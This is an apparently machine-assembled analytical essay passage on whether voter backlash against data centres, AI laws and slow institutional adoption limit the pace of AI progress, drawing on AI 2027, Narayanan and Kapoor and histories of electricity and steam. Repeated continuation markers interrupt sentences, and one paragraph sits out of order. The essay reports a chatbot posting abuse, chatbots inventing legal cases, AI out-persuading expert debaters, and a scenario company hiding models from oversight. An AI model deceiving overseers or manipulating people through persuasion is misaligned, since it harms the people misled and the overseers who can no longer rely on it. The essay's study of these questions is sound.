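Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AP's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reports that voters approved restrictions on data centres the same day in 44 of the 45 local referendums with complete counts. It also cites Data Center Watch's finding that 32 of the 34 winning governors support tighter rules and 12 of them back bans or moratoriums. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for a pause on data centres.

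AI's effect on votes is harder to measure. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. In the AP poll, only about a quarter called data centres crucial, far fewer than chose corruption or the cost of living. The NBC figure is higher partly because it combines two answers and covers AI as well as data centres.

*How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis that found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster building were the most likely to lose. This is weak evidence on its own, because a Democratic landslide would have removed many Republicans whatever they thought of data centres.

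The effect on candidates is clearer. David Crowley, the Democrat who won in Wisconsin, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him over it, then supported one. AI industry money did little to counter this. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reports that Leading the Future, a pro-AI campaign group with more than $100 million, lost the only competitive race it entered. A rival group that wants more regulation received at least $20 million from Anthropic.

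### How much computing power is at stake

Goldman Sachs expects the Democratic midterm victories to bring brief halts that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data-centre capacity, according to Li and Li in *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates the power of data center opponents*. The bank's forecast for 2028 remains high, and Reuters' *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power and gas demand* reports that another 52 gigawatts could come online that year. Head Topics' *Goldman Sachs Forecasts 52 Gigawatts of US Data Center Power by 2028* (2026), a summary of the same research, adds that the country will gain about 18 gigawatts in 2026 and that builders have not started on roughly half of the 2028 capacity.

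If the 45% share applies to 2028, about 23 of that year's 52 gigawatts are exposed. A pause on approvals mostly affects projects that builders haven't started, so a rough estimate is that 12 gigawatts, or 23% of the year's additions, are at real risk. If all 12 slipped into a later year, the country would still add 40 gigawatts in 2028, more than twice as much as in 2026.

Even if the world's whole stock of AI computing power, not just one year's American additions, were 23% smaller than planned, it would reach its planned size only about two and a half months late, because it doubles every seven months. Opposition would matter more if it led to a lasting restriction that cut the growth rate by 23%. The stock would then double every nine months, and after three years it would be less than half its planned size, or about eight months behind.

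Some of this delay would happen anyway. CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center* reports that Goldman expects only 50 to 60% of planned capacity to start on schedule. Expensive power and shortages of equipment and workers are among the obstacles it lists. A one-year moratorium adds little delay to a project already waiting years for a grid connection.

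Analysts at HSBC told Reuters that data centres might simply move from Texas to other states. But Gordon Johnson of the investment adviser GLJ Research thinks a longer pause could stall 13 gigawatts in Texas alone. In CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*, he says Hinojosa needs no new law to extend the pause, because she only has to keep Abbott's suspension in place. In the same report, the strategist Seema Shah points out that higher costs for new sites make existing ones more valuable. A pause could therefore strengthen the companies that already own the most computing power, even though it slows them too.

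OpenAI may already be adjusting. Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), a partisan article against moratoriums, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for next year's construction.

### Laws on developing AI and laws on using it

| Measure | What it does | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
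| Local data-centre ban | Stops construction | Computing power |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Lets the European Commission demand information, evaluate models and restrict or withdraw them from the EU market | Release, and indirectly development |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Makes the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | What officials and the public know |
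| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Imposes similar duties, with quick reporting of incidents | What officials and the public know |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Commits six companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Oversight inside companies |
| Colorado's AI law, rewritten in May 2026 | Requires notice, mainly when AI plays a part in important decisions about people | Adoption |

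Of these measures, only the local ban directly limits how much a company can train. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since August 2026, are the strongest in any AI law discussed here. A company that loses access to European customers loses revenue, but it can keep training and using the model elsewhere. The White House accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

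The two state reporting laws could still affect the pace of development by giving the public information to react to. SB 53 would make it harder to keep models as secret as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, because the largest developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The federal government has tried to weaken state laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them, and denied some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the privacy group's complaint that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. In this case, federal pressure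 probably removed a brake on adoption but had little effect on the pace of development.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, areas where New York and California have acted. One sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, wants to rewrite it so that stricter state laws survive. Broader federal restrictions seem likely to take longer. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own authority.

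Donald Trump, who wants data centres built faster, warned in November that the United States could fall behind China if the backlash slowed construction. He also threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, though he hadn't yet told his staff about the idea and it is unclear how he would enforce it. The tax might help opponents of data centres, because companies turned away by local voters would find it harder to build abroad.

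In November the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to address the complaint, according to América TeVé's *Trump amaga con sanciones a empresas de EEUU*. It would speed up approvals for power plants and transmission lines and make data centres pay for their own electricity and grid upgrades. If it became law and lowered household bills, public anger could lead to more computing power.

### Backlash inside the scenarios

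CFG's Plateau scenario has the fullest public backlash of the three. In its "Decentralised mayhem" ending, criminals use an open model with its safeguards removed to attack small companies and local governments. Protests break out in major capitals, and few protesters distinguish between open and closed models. Because governments cannot recall copies of the model, the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest models in the scenario had exceeded 10^27 operations two years earlier.

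The ban does not limit training, and by mid-2028 the companies with closed models have released more powerful ones, which they sell to small businesses as protection against the attacks. In CFG's scenario, public anger therefore changes who controls AI more than how fast it improves.

In *AI 2027*, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, but the companies carry on. A year later, a public outcry helps tip the committee's vote in one ending but not in the other. The scenario has no equivalent of the actual elections of autumn 2026, in which voters rewarded candidates who promised to restrict the industry.

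In *AI 2040*, the president makes the deal with China in 2028 or 2029, so the 2028 campaign is the natural time for voters to influence it. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that controls on giant data centres would not be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

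### Does fast progress provoke its own brake?

That disagreement matters for the idea that AI cannot advance very fast without provoking a reaction that slows it down. The reaction of 2026 was mostly to data centers, and it will grow with AI as long as progress requires many more of them. If the research feedback loop lets developers improve their models with the chips they already have, capability could rise quickly without new data centers for people to oppose.

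Refusing new data centres would also come too late to slow development in AI 2027. A council that refuses a data centre in 2026 removes computing power that would have arrived in about 2028, but the scenario's leading company, OpenBrain, gets from an automated coder to superintelligence in less than a year, using data centres it already has.

Job losses might provoke a reaction that follows AI's abilities more closely, but people lose jobs to AI only once firms adopt it. If adoption is slow, a company could make enormous progress in private before the public felt much effect. Incidents can prompt a faster response. OpenAI stopped some of its training within weeks of the break-in at Hugging Face, though the company made that decision itself.

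### Does rivalry between states override opposition?

The opposite view is that competition with China will overwhelm any local resistance. One fund manager told Li and Li that data centres are too important to that competition for Democrats to restrict them much. Trump plainly agrees that they are important, and his administration has pushed hard against state AI laws.

Local officials have mostly not behaved that way. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, promised to win "the battle of AI supremacy" when he announced a $20 billion Amazon project, but in August 2026 he signed an order aimed at limiting data centres. Abbott retreated similarly in a state that had courted the industry for years. The benefits of beating China are spread across the country, while the noise and higher bills fall on particular towns, whose residents vote for the officials who decide.

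Rivalry seems to prevail where the federal government has authority, as in export controls and lawsuits against states, but not where a township decides what can be built on its land. That could change if Washington came to see a short delay as dangerous. A delay of two and a half months matters little in a forecast of the 2030s, but it is longer than OpenBrain's lead in AI 2027 when its committee votes on Agent-4. A president who believed the country's lead was that short would have a strong reason to overrule the townships.

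## The case that adoption and institutions set the speed of change

Voters and township boards can slow data centre construction, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades even where nobody opposes it. They explain the delay stage by stage.

### Four stages and what slows each one

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with methods, the techniques and models that give AI its abilities. They grant that methods have improved fast, but they also see limits. Chips and money are scarce, and researchers crowd around popular ideas, which led the field to neglect neural networks for decades. They cite a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas break through less easily in fields that publish more papers.

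Applications, the products that people use, come next. Some are now easy to build, and a language model makes a translation app almost trivial. But where mistakes have serious consequences, developers have to learn from real use, and they can widen that use only as fast as safety allows. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets the cars drive in more realistic conditions and the new data improves the software. That loop took more than two decades because a crash does far more harm than a lost game. Much of what other organisations know is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

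In the third stage, early adoption, people start to use the product and learn what it is good for. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is no help to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the disease. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures explain why institutions are slow to trust complex models. They examined about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. The sepsis case gives institutions a reason to be cautious, but it is weaker evidence that they are, since hospitals were already using the tool when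 its faults came to light.

Ordinary users are also slow to adopt new capabilities. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day, according to a guide to the essay that the two published in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology.

Structural adaptation is the last and slowest stage. Firms redesign jobs, and legislators and professional bodies change rules, much as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings before they could benefit much from electric motors. Nobody can do this alone, and sometimes it doesn't happen at all. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost.

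Narayanan gave a more recent example in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then deliver something they understand well enough to take responsibility for. Coding agents reduce the work of writing code, which was perhaps a third of the job, while the other two parts may be growing. He says adaptation has not really started, even in a profession that adopted AI earlier than most.

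### If methods could advance at any speed

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that their argument that AI's effects will be slow holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". They reason that both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it, so the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant to the effects. For example, a far better model might propose new drugs sooner, but clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

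This is a strong answer to the first half of the test for a master driver, because it implies that the pace of capability progress could vary across its whole range without changing the outcome much. In his keynote, Narayanan went further, saying that AI's economic potential already exists and that no capability milestone will unlock it. He said that if models stopped improving tomorrow, people would still work through the barriers over a couple of decades.

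The claim fits wages and growth better than it fits accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened without any adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the remedy is still outside the model, in better security at companies like Hugging Face. That is reasonable, but how long these companies have to improve their security depends on the pace of capability progress. The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs its own analysis.

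The blogger oliviahelens raises a different objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers that the wrong question. The blogger thinks it matters more whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The LessWrong version of the essay adds that gradual effects, at least at first, don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is logically fair, because both accounts predict a slow start, so a slow start can't decide between them.

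### Leverage at deployment

If AI's effects depend on deployment, most of the chances to shape them also come during deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A model writing a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who wrote the message, and defenders can use AI to improve them.

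They call their general approach resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. It includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government, and help for defenders who want to adopt AI. They reject nonproliferation, which uses export controls, licences or bans on open models to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. They argue that it would be hard to enforce and would leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect them all.

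They also admit that the two worldviews lead to opposite policies. Open models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could let a superintelligence loose if it isn't. They advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, which is hard with open models because nobody can recall one after its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience partly because they distrust forecasts. They argue that estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary between forecasters by orders of magnitude because there is no record of similar events or precise model to base them on. In the guide, they cite a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, as an example. "What 2026 looks like" described the technology very accurately but, as he later conceded, was mostly wrong about its social effects. When the *AI 2027* team asks what the world will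 look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer because they think people and institutions will decide that.

Institutions can also speed up adoption. A US law passed in 2000 made electronic signatures valid and helped online commerce grow, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation of self-driving cars rewarded careful companies. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, deployed more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind.

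### The boldest users

Scott Alexander replied for the *AI 2027* team in the summer of 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative users, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the speed of adoption. He gives the example of Grok, the social network X's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours after an update. X took it down, then restored it, and people immediately went back to asking it for facts.

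Alexander also thinks chatbots can spread in a way that older tools could not. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor needed its medical director's approval, months of technical work and staff training, while a doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can ask ChatGPT without anyone's permission. Alexander, himself a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says the figure matches what he sees among colleagues. Lawyers also use chatbots without asking anyone, which becomes public when one of them cites a case that the chatbot invented.

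Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. Their guide in AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. The two surveys probably measured different things, and "clinical decisions" can cover a good deal of looking things up. One figure is more than six times the other, so neither side can say with much confidence how far doctors rely on AI.

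Alexander's argument seems right about early adoption but much weaker about structural adaptation. A bold doctor can decide how she checks a treatment plan, but not who is liable for a mistake, how many people the hospital employs or what insurers will pay for, and most of the economic gain depends on changes of that sort. Bold users may be enough to create safety risks, however, because one reckless deployment can cause an accident while other hospitals are still deciding whether to use AI. Alexander is also thinking mainly of a few adopters, especially AI companies, whose use of AI could matter more than everyone else's.

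He also disputes the claimed limit on how fast applications can develop. Teenagers learn to drive within months, though they practise only now and then, and some drive tolerably after 10 to 20 hours. If self-driving cars needed two decades, that was because their software learned inefficiently from its data, and developers may be able to improve on that. He sees no reason why AI should stop at human efficiency either. This is a good objection to treating the self-driving record as a law, but it doesn't remove the delay involved in proving safety. However fast a car learns to drive, it has to cover a very long distance before anyone can show that it rarely kills people.

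In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to answer Alexander point by point, because they think he misidentifies the disagreement. For Alexander, the main issue is recursive self-improvement, which he expects within two to ten years and thinks would remove the other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss it, because the obstacles they care about are outside the AI system and a better technical design would not remove them. In a footnote, however, they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. That fits poorly with their claim that their argument holds at any speed of progress in methods.

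### How narrow the dispute is

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. The joint essay in *Asterisk* followed in November.

Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI. Until then, when AI takes over one task, people can usually move to another, and some other step limits the speed of the whole process. Both also accept that things would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Such a system would by definition learn new tasks at least as well as the best humans, so workers would have no obvious tasks to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework would have failed or stopped being useful in such a world.

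Their claim about arbitrary speed therefore has a limit. They can maintain it because they treat strong AGI as a property of a system together with its environment, which developers could build only through long use in the real world, however fast their methods improved. If they are right, this would give institutions time to adapt. The *AI 2027* team adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, if the last steps towards it take a long time.

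This matters for the second half of the master-driver test, because if a sufficiently capable system could do its own integrating and retraining, the speed of diffusion would depend partly on capability. Both sides seem to accept this for extremely capable systems, but they disagree about how much it applies earlier, as systems get better at fitting into workplaces that nobody has redesigned.

The *AI 2027* team agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on much about the rest of this decade. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They all say that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that a secret burst of rapid improvement inside a company would be dangerous. They also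 agree that nobody has solved alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage the consequences, while the *AI 2027* team expects those controls to fail once AI far exceeds human ability.

### The prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that people can check sooner. They argued that AI can far outperform people at chess because speed matters there, but that chance limits performance in many real tasks, and skilled people are already close to that limit. They therefore predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. The humans in this comparison included teams and people using simple automated tools.

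Metaculus (2026), a site that runs forecasting contests, said in February that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

| Date in 2026 | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February | Metaculus's benchmark against professional forecasters | Professionals ahead |
| Spring | Metaculus Cup, open to humans and AI | Humans first and second, an AI third |
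| July | ForecastBench, a continually updated set of questions | AI and skilled human forecasters statistically indistinguishable |
| September | Summer Metaculus Cup | AIs first, second and fifth |

The July result came from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports it with some caution about the tournaments. One man in Texas built the bot that won the summer Cup, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reports that Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning.

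The Cup win doesn't meet the terms of the prediction. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they compete as individuals. The questions also cover topics well outside geopolitics, such as the price of oil and an outbreak of hantavirus. A Cup lasts only four months, and with about fifty questions, luck counts for a lot. AI also seems to do worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. Experts who spoke to Alexander for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI still trailed the best humans on such questions.

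Lasting parity would roughly fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. In the earlier post, Alexander put the best bots at about 31 on Metaculus's scale and professionals at about 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate AI would catch up in about six months and then pull ahead. He admits that he never found a decisive refutation of the forecasting prediction, and calls it a great test case. If AI levels off near the best humans, their claim about a limit will look good. He expects a decisive answer within two years.

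The way the bots win fits less well with the claim in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide that forecasting is unlike chess because computation gives AI no decisive advantage. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AI can do in half an hour the research that would take its author a week. One bot read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files. Speed doesn't make the world more predictable, but it appears to bring a forecaster closer to the limit of what can be predicted than most people have time to get.

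The guide also makes the prediction harder to test. Alexander had argued that there is no reason to treat the human level as a ceiling, since the best known forecasters have changed since 1980: first pundits, then individual "superforecasters", then teams of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant a fixed ceiling, because people improve with better data and tools, including AI. But if the human team may use the best AI available, it can copy the AI's forecast and never lose by much. The original wording, which specified "simple automated tools", makes for a fairer test.

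### The prediction about persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), most of whose authors work at Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute. In their first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

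The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further still. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the same AI and see what it would have written in their place. Coaching narrowed the gap only to 4.1 points. But the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's reply length and writing speed. Before those limits, a debater typically wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 almost at once.

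AI therefore did meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuasion, but in a kind of persuasion that the prediction excludes, since agreeing with a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice. The final experiment comes closer to testing the prediction because people gave up real money. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already responded to an earlier test in which people gave away a £20 bonus. They pointed out that people often give to charity of their own accord, so persuading them to donate doesn't require persuading them to act against their interests. A test that met the prediction's terms would require AI to persuade people to do themselves real harm. An ethics board is unlikely to allow that, so better evidence may have to come from records of fraud.

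The study is stronger evidence against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people are slower than machines, but say that this is irrelevant in most areas. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's speed and volume accounted for all of its lead over the coached debaters in written argument. It matters little to a campaign or a group of scammers whether their AI persuades people through eloquence or speed.

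### Reliability and the exception for a discontinuity

The most direct evidence for a gap between capability and usefulness comes from Narayanan's own team. He described the study in the July keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology. People who deploy AI agents name reliability as their main worry, so the team measured it separately from accuracy. It used ten to twelve metrics in four groups:

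- consistency, or whether the agent does equally well each time it tries the same task
- robustness to small changes in the environment
- calibration, or whether the agent can tell that it got something wrong
- operational safety, or whether people can recover from its failures

Suppose an insurer has 100 kinds of claim and an agent that is 70% accurate. If the agent always gets the same 70 kinds right, the insurer can automate those and give the rest to its staff. If it fails at random on 30% of all claims, someone has to check every claim. The benchmarks the team examined give the agent the same score in both cases.

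The team used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks. This would explain why many firms still use AI as an assistant. The size of the result depends on which metrics the team chose and how it combined them, and other groups would need to replicate it.

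Reliability is also weak evidence for a theory about institutions. Narayanan lists it with regulation and unwritten knowledge among the barriers that no laboratory will solve. But two aspects of reliability, consistency and calibration, depend largely on the model and the software around it. Developers could plausibly improve both through research. If they did, a barrier that now looks like slow diffusion would fall at the speed of capability progress, though liability rules and working habits would remain.

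Narayanan's team is also trying to replace benchmarks with what it calls open-world evaluations, in a project named CRUX. In these, an agent attempts a long, messy task outside a test suite, and people study what it did. In one completed evaluation, agents had to build an app and get it into Apple's App Store. In another, agents get a few thousand dollars to work on unpublished research questions, as in the test by Kirgis's team. Such tests measure judgement better than an automatic score does, but they are too expensive and too few to produce a trend line like METR's.

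In the keynote, Narayanan said that his framework is correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He doesn't think a company's announcement of self-improvement would be enough to establish one. The company might mean only that a model had proposed thousands of small changes and kept the ones that worked, which wouldn't automatically bring humanlike AI or a transformed economy. Or it might mean that AI had replaced the creativity of the whole worldwide research community. A breakthrough counts as a discontinuity if it makes AI's future effects look very different from its past ones, and people may not be able to recognise one until those effects have begun.

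## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took to pay off

Narayanan expects firms to need decades to adapt to AI, based on history and especially on the electrification of factories. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time and prompts further inventions. Steam power and computers are the other standard examples. All three took decades to raise productivity much, but for different reasons, and those reasons matter more for AI than the length of the delay.

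### The factory with one engine

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor's ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

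Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the existing shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. In the 1890s, some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, which workers could switch off when the group was idle. This typically saved 20 to 25% of the coal, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest savings lowered costs by less than 1%.

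The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had hung, and extend a building without stopping production. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied many of these reports, but even a much smaller gain would have been worth far more than the saving on coal.

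| Year | Electric motors' share of power for factory machinery | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | About 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Devine's figures for American manufacturing show that the spread of electric motors explains little of the growth in productivity by itself. Motors' share of factory power rose by about 28 percentage points in the decade to 1919 and by 25 in the next, but output per hour grew by about 1.2% a year in the first decade and 5.6% in the second. David (1990) wrote that observers in 1900 could have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The remark fits factories in 1919 quite well, though dynamos weren't yet everywhere in factories in 1900.

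By 1904 most observers expected individual electric motors to drive nearly all large factory tools eventually, but the method became common only after the First World War. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines around motors, which a 1928 textbook still described as a trend. Cheap power had to come from large utilities, which overtook factories' own generators only around 1914. The most important reason for the delay, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003), was that it did not pay to replace old plants that still worked. The investment boom of the 1920s gave firms a good opportunity to build new ones.

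David and Wright also caution against giving electricity all the credit. Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. But mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively and kept workers longer, which suited factories where one mistake could disrupt the whole flow of production. The 40-year gap between Edison's first power stations and the boom therefore depended partly on lucky timing, and another technology could have better or worse luck.

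### Steam was slow because early engines were poor

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, and it hardly affected British growth for 60 years. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, splits growth in output per worker into the part that comes from more equipment and the part that comes from more efficient equipment. By his estimate, steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to British growth from 1760 to 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year in the 1850s and 1860s, and more than half of that came from railways. The version published in 2004 puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

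Mill owners kept using water power because it remained cheaper than steam for many purposes. Watt's engine burned two and a half times as much coal for the same power as the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, which needed much better boilers. Steam spread quickly once it was cheap. In a typical Lancashire cotton mill, the annual cost of one steam horsepower fell from about £20 in 1830 to about £8 in 1870.

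The steam engine supports the pace-first account more than people on either side usually notice. When the payoff came depended largely on the quality of the engines, so faster improvement would have brought it forward. Narayanan could reply that using the engines helped to improve them. High-pressure steam developed first in Cornwall, where coal was expensive and tin mines had a reason to persist with it.

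Computers combine the two patterns. Crafts reports estimates that computing and communications equipment added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, 0.87 points in the early 1990s and 1.79 points from 1996 to 2001. Even the lowest of these is well above steam's peak, and Crafts suggests that the real puzzle is why people expected so much more of computers so soon. About 43% of the 1.79 points came from rapid efficiency gains in the industry that made the equipment, which are closer to capability progress than to diffusion. Most of the rest came from other firms buying more of the equipment. The estimates don't separate out any gains from reorganising work around computers.

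| Technology | Starting point | Largest measured effect | Gap | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–70 | About 80 years | Early engines were expensive to run |
| Electricity in American factories | First sales of electric power, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years | Plants and machines built around shafts |
| Computers in the United States | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1996–2001, the end of the data | About 25 years | Firms owned little computing equipment at first |

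The gaps get shorter, but three cases are too few to establish a trend, and each gap depends on the starting point. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, a gap of 25 to 40 years would put AI's largest effect between 2047 and 2062. Counting from the advances in neural networks around 2012 would put it between 2037 and 2052. Nobody can say which starting point is right, so forecasters can choose one that gives the answer they want.

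### Arrival in other countries

Economists have also measured adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Later studies covering more technologies found similar averages of 42 years (*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, 2022) and 41 years (*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026).

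Individual cases vary widely around the average. In a 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper, the standard deviation was 39 years, nearly as large as the average. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, while differences between countries explained only 18%. An average over steamships, telephones and computers is therefore weak evidence about any one new technology.

Adoption lags have also shortened. Fink and colleagues estimate a lag of 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 15 years for those invented after 2000. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because technologies invented after 2000 haven't existed long enough to show a 50-year lag. But Comin and Hobijn found that adoption sped up over two centuries, so the trend began long before the internet.

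Fink and colleagues also estimate that, once a technology has arrived, developing economies use it only 53% as intensively as advanced ones. That gap has widened for older technologies, though it seems to be closing for the newest. A chatbot can arrive in most countries almost at once, so AI could have an adoption lag near zero and still take decades to pay off. Electricity followed a similar pattern in the United States, where inventors and firms were involved from the beginning but factories still waited 40 years for it to pay off.

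### Which countries gained most

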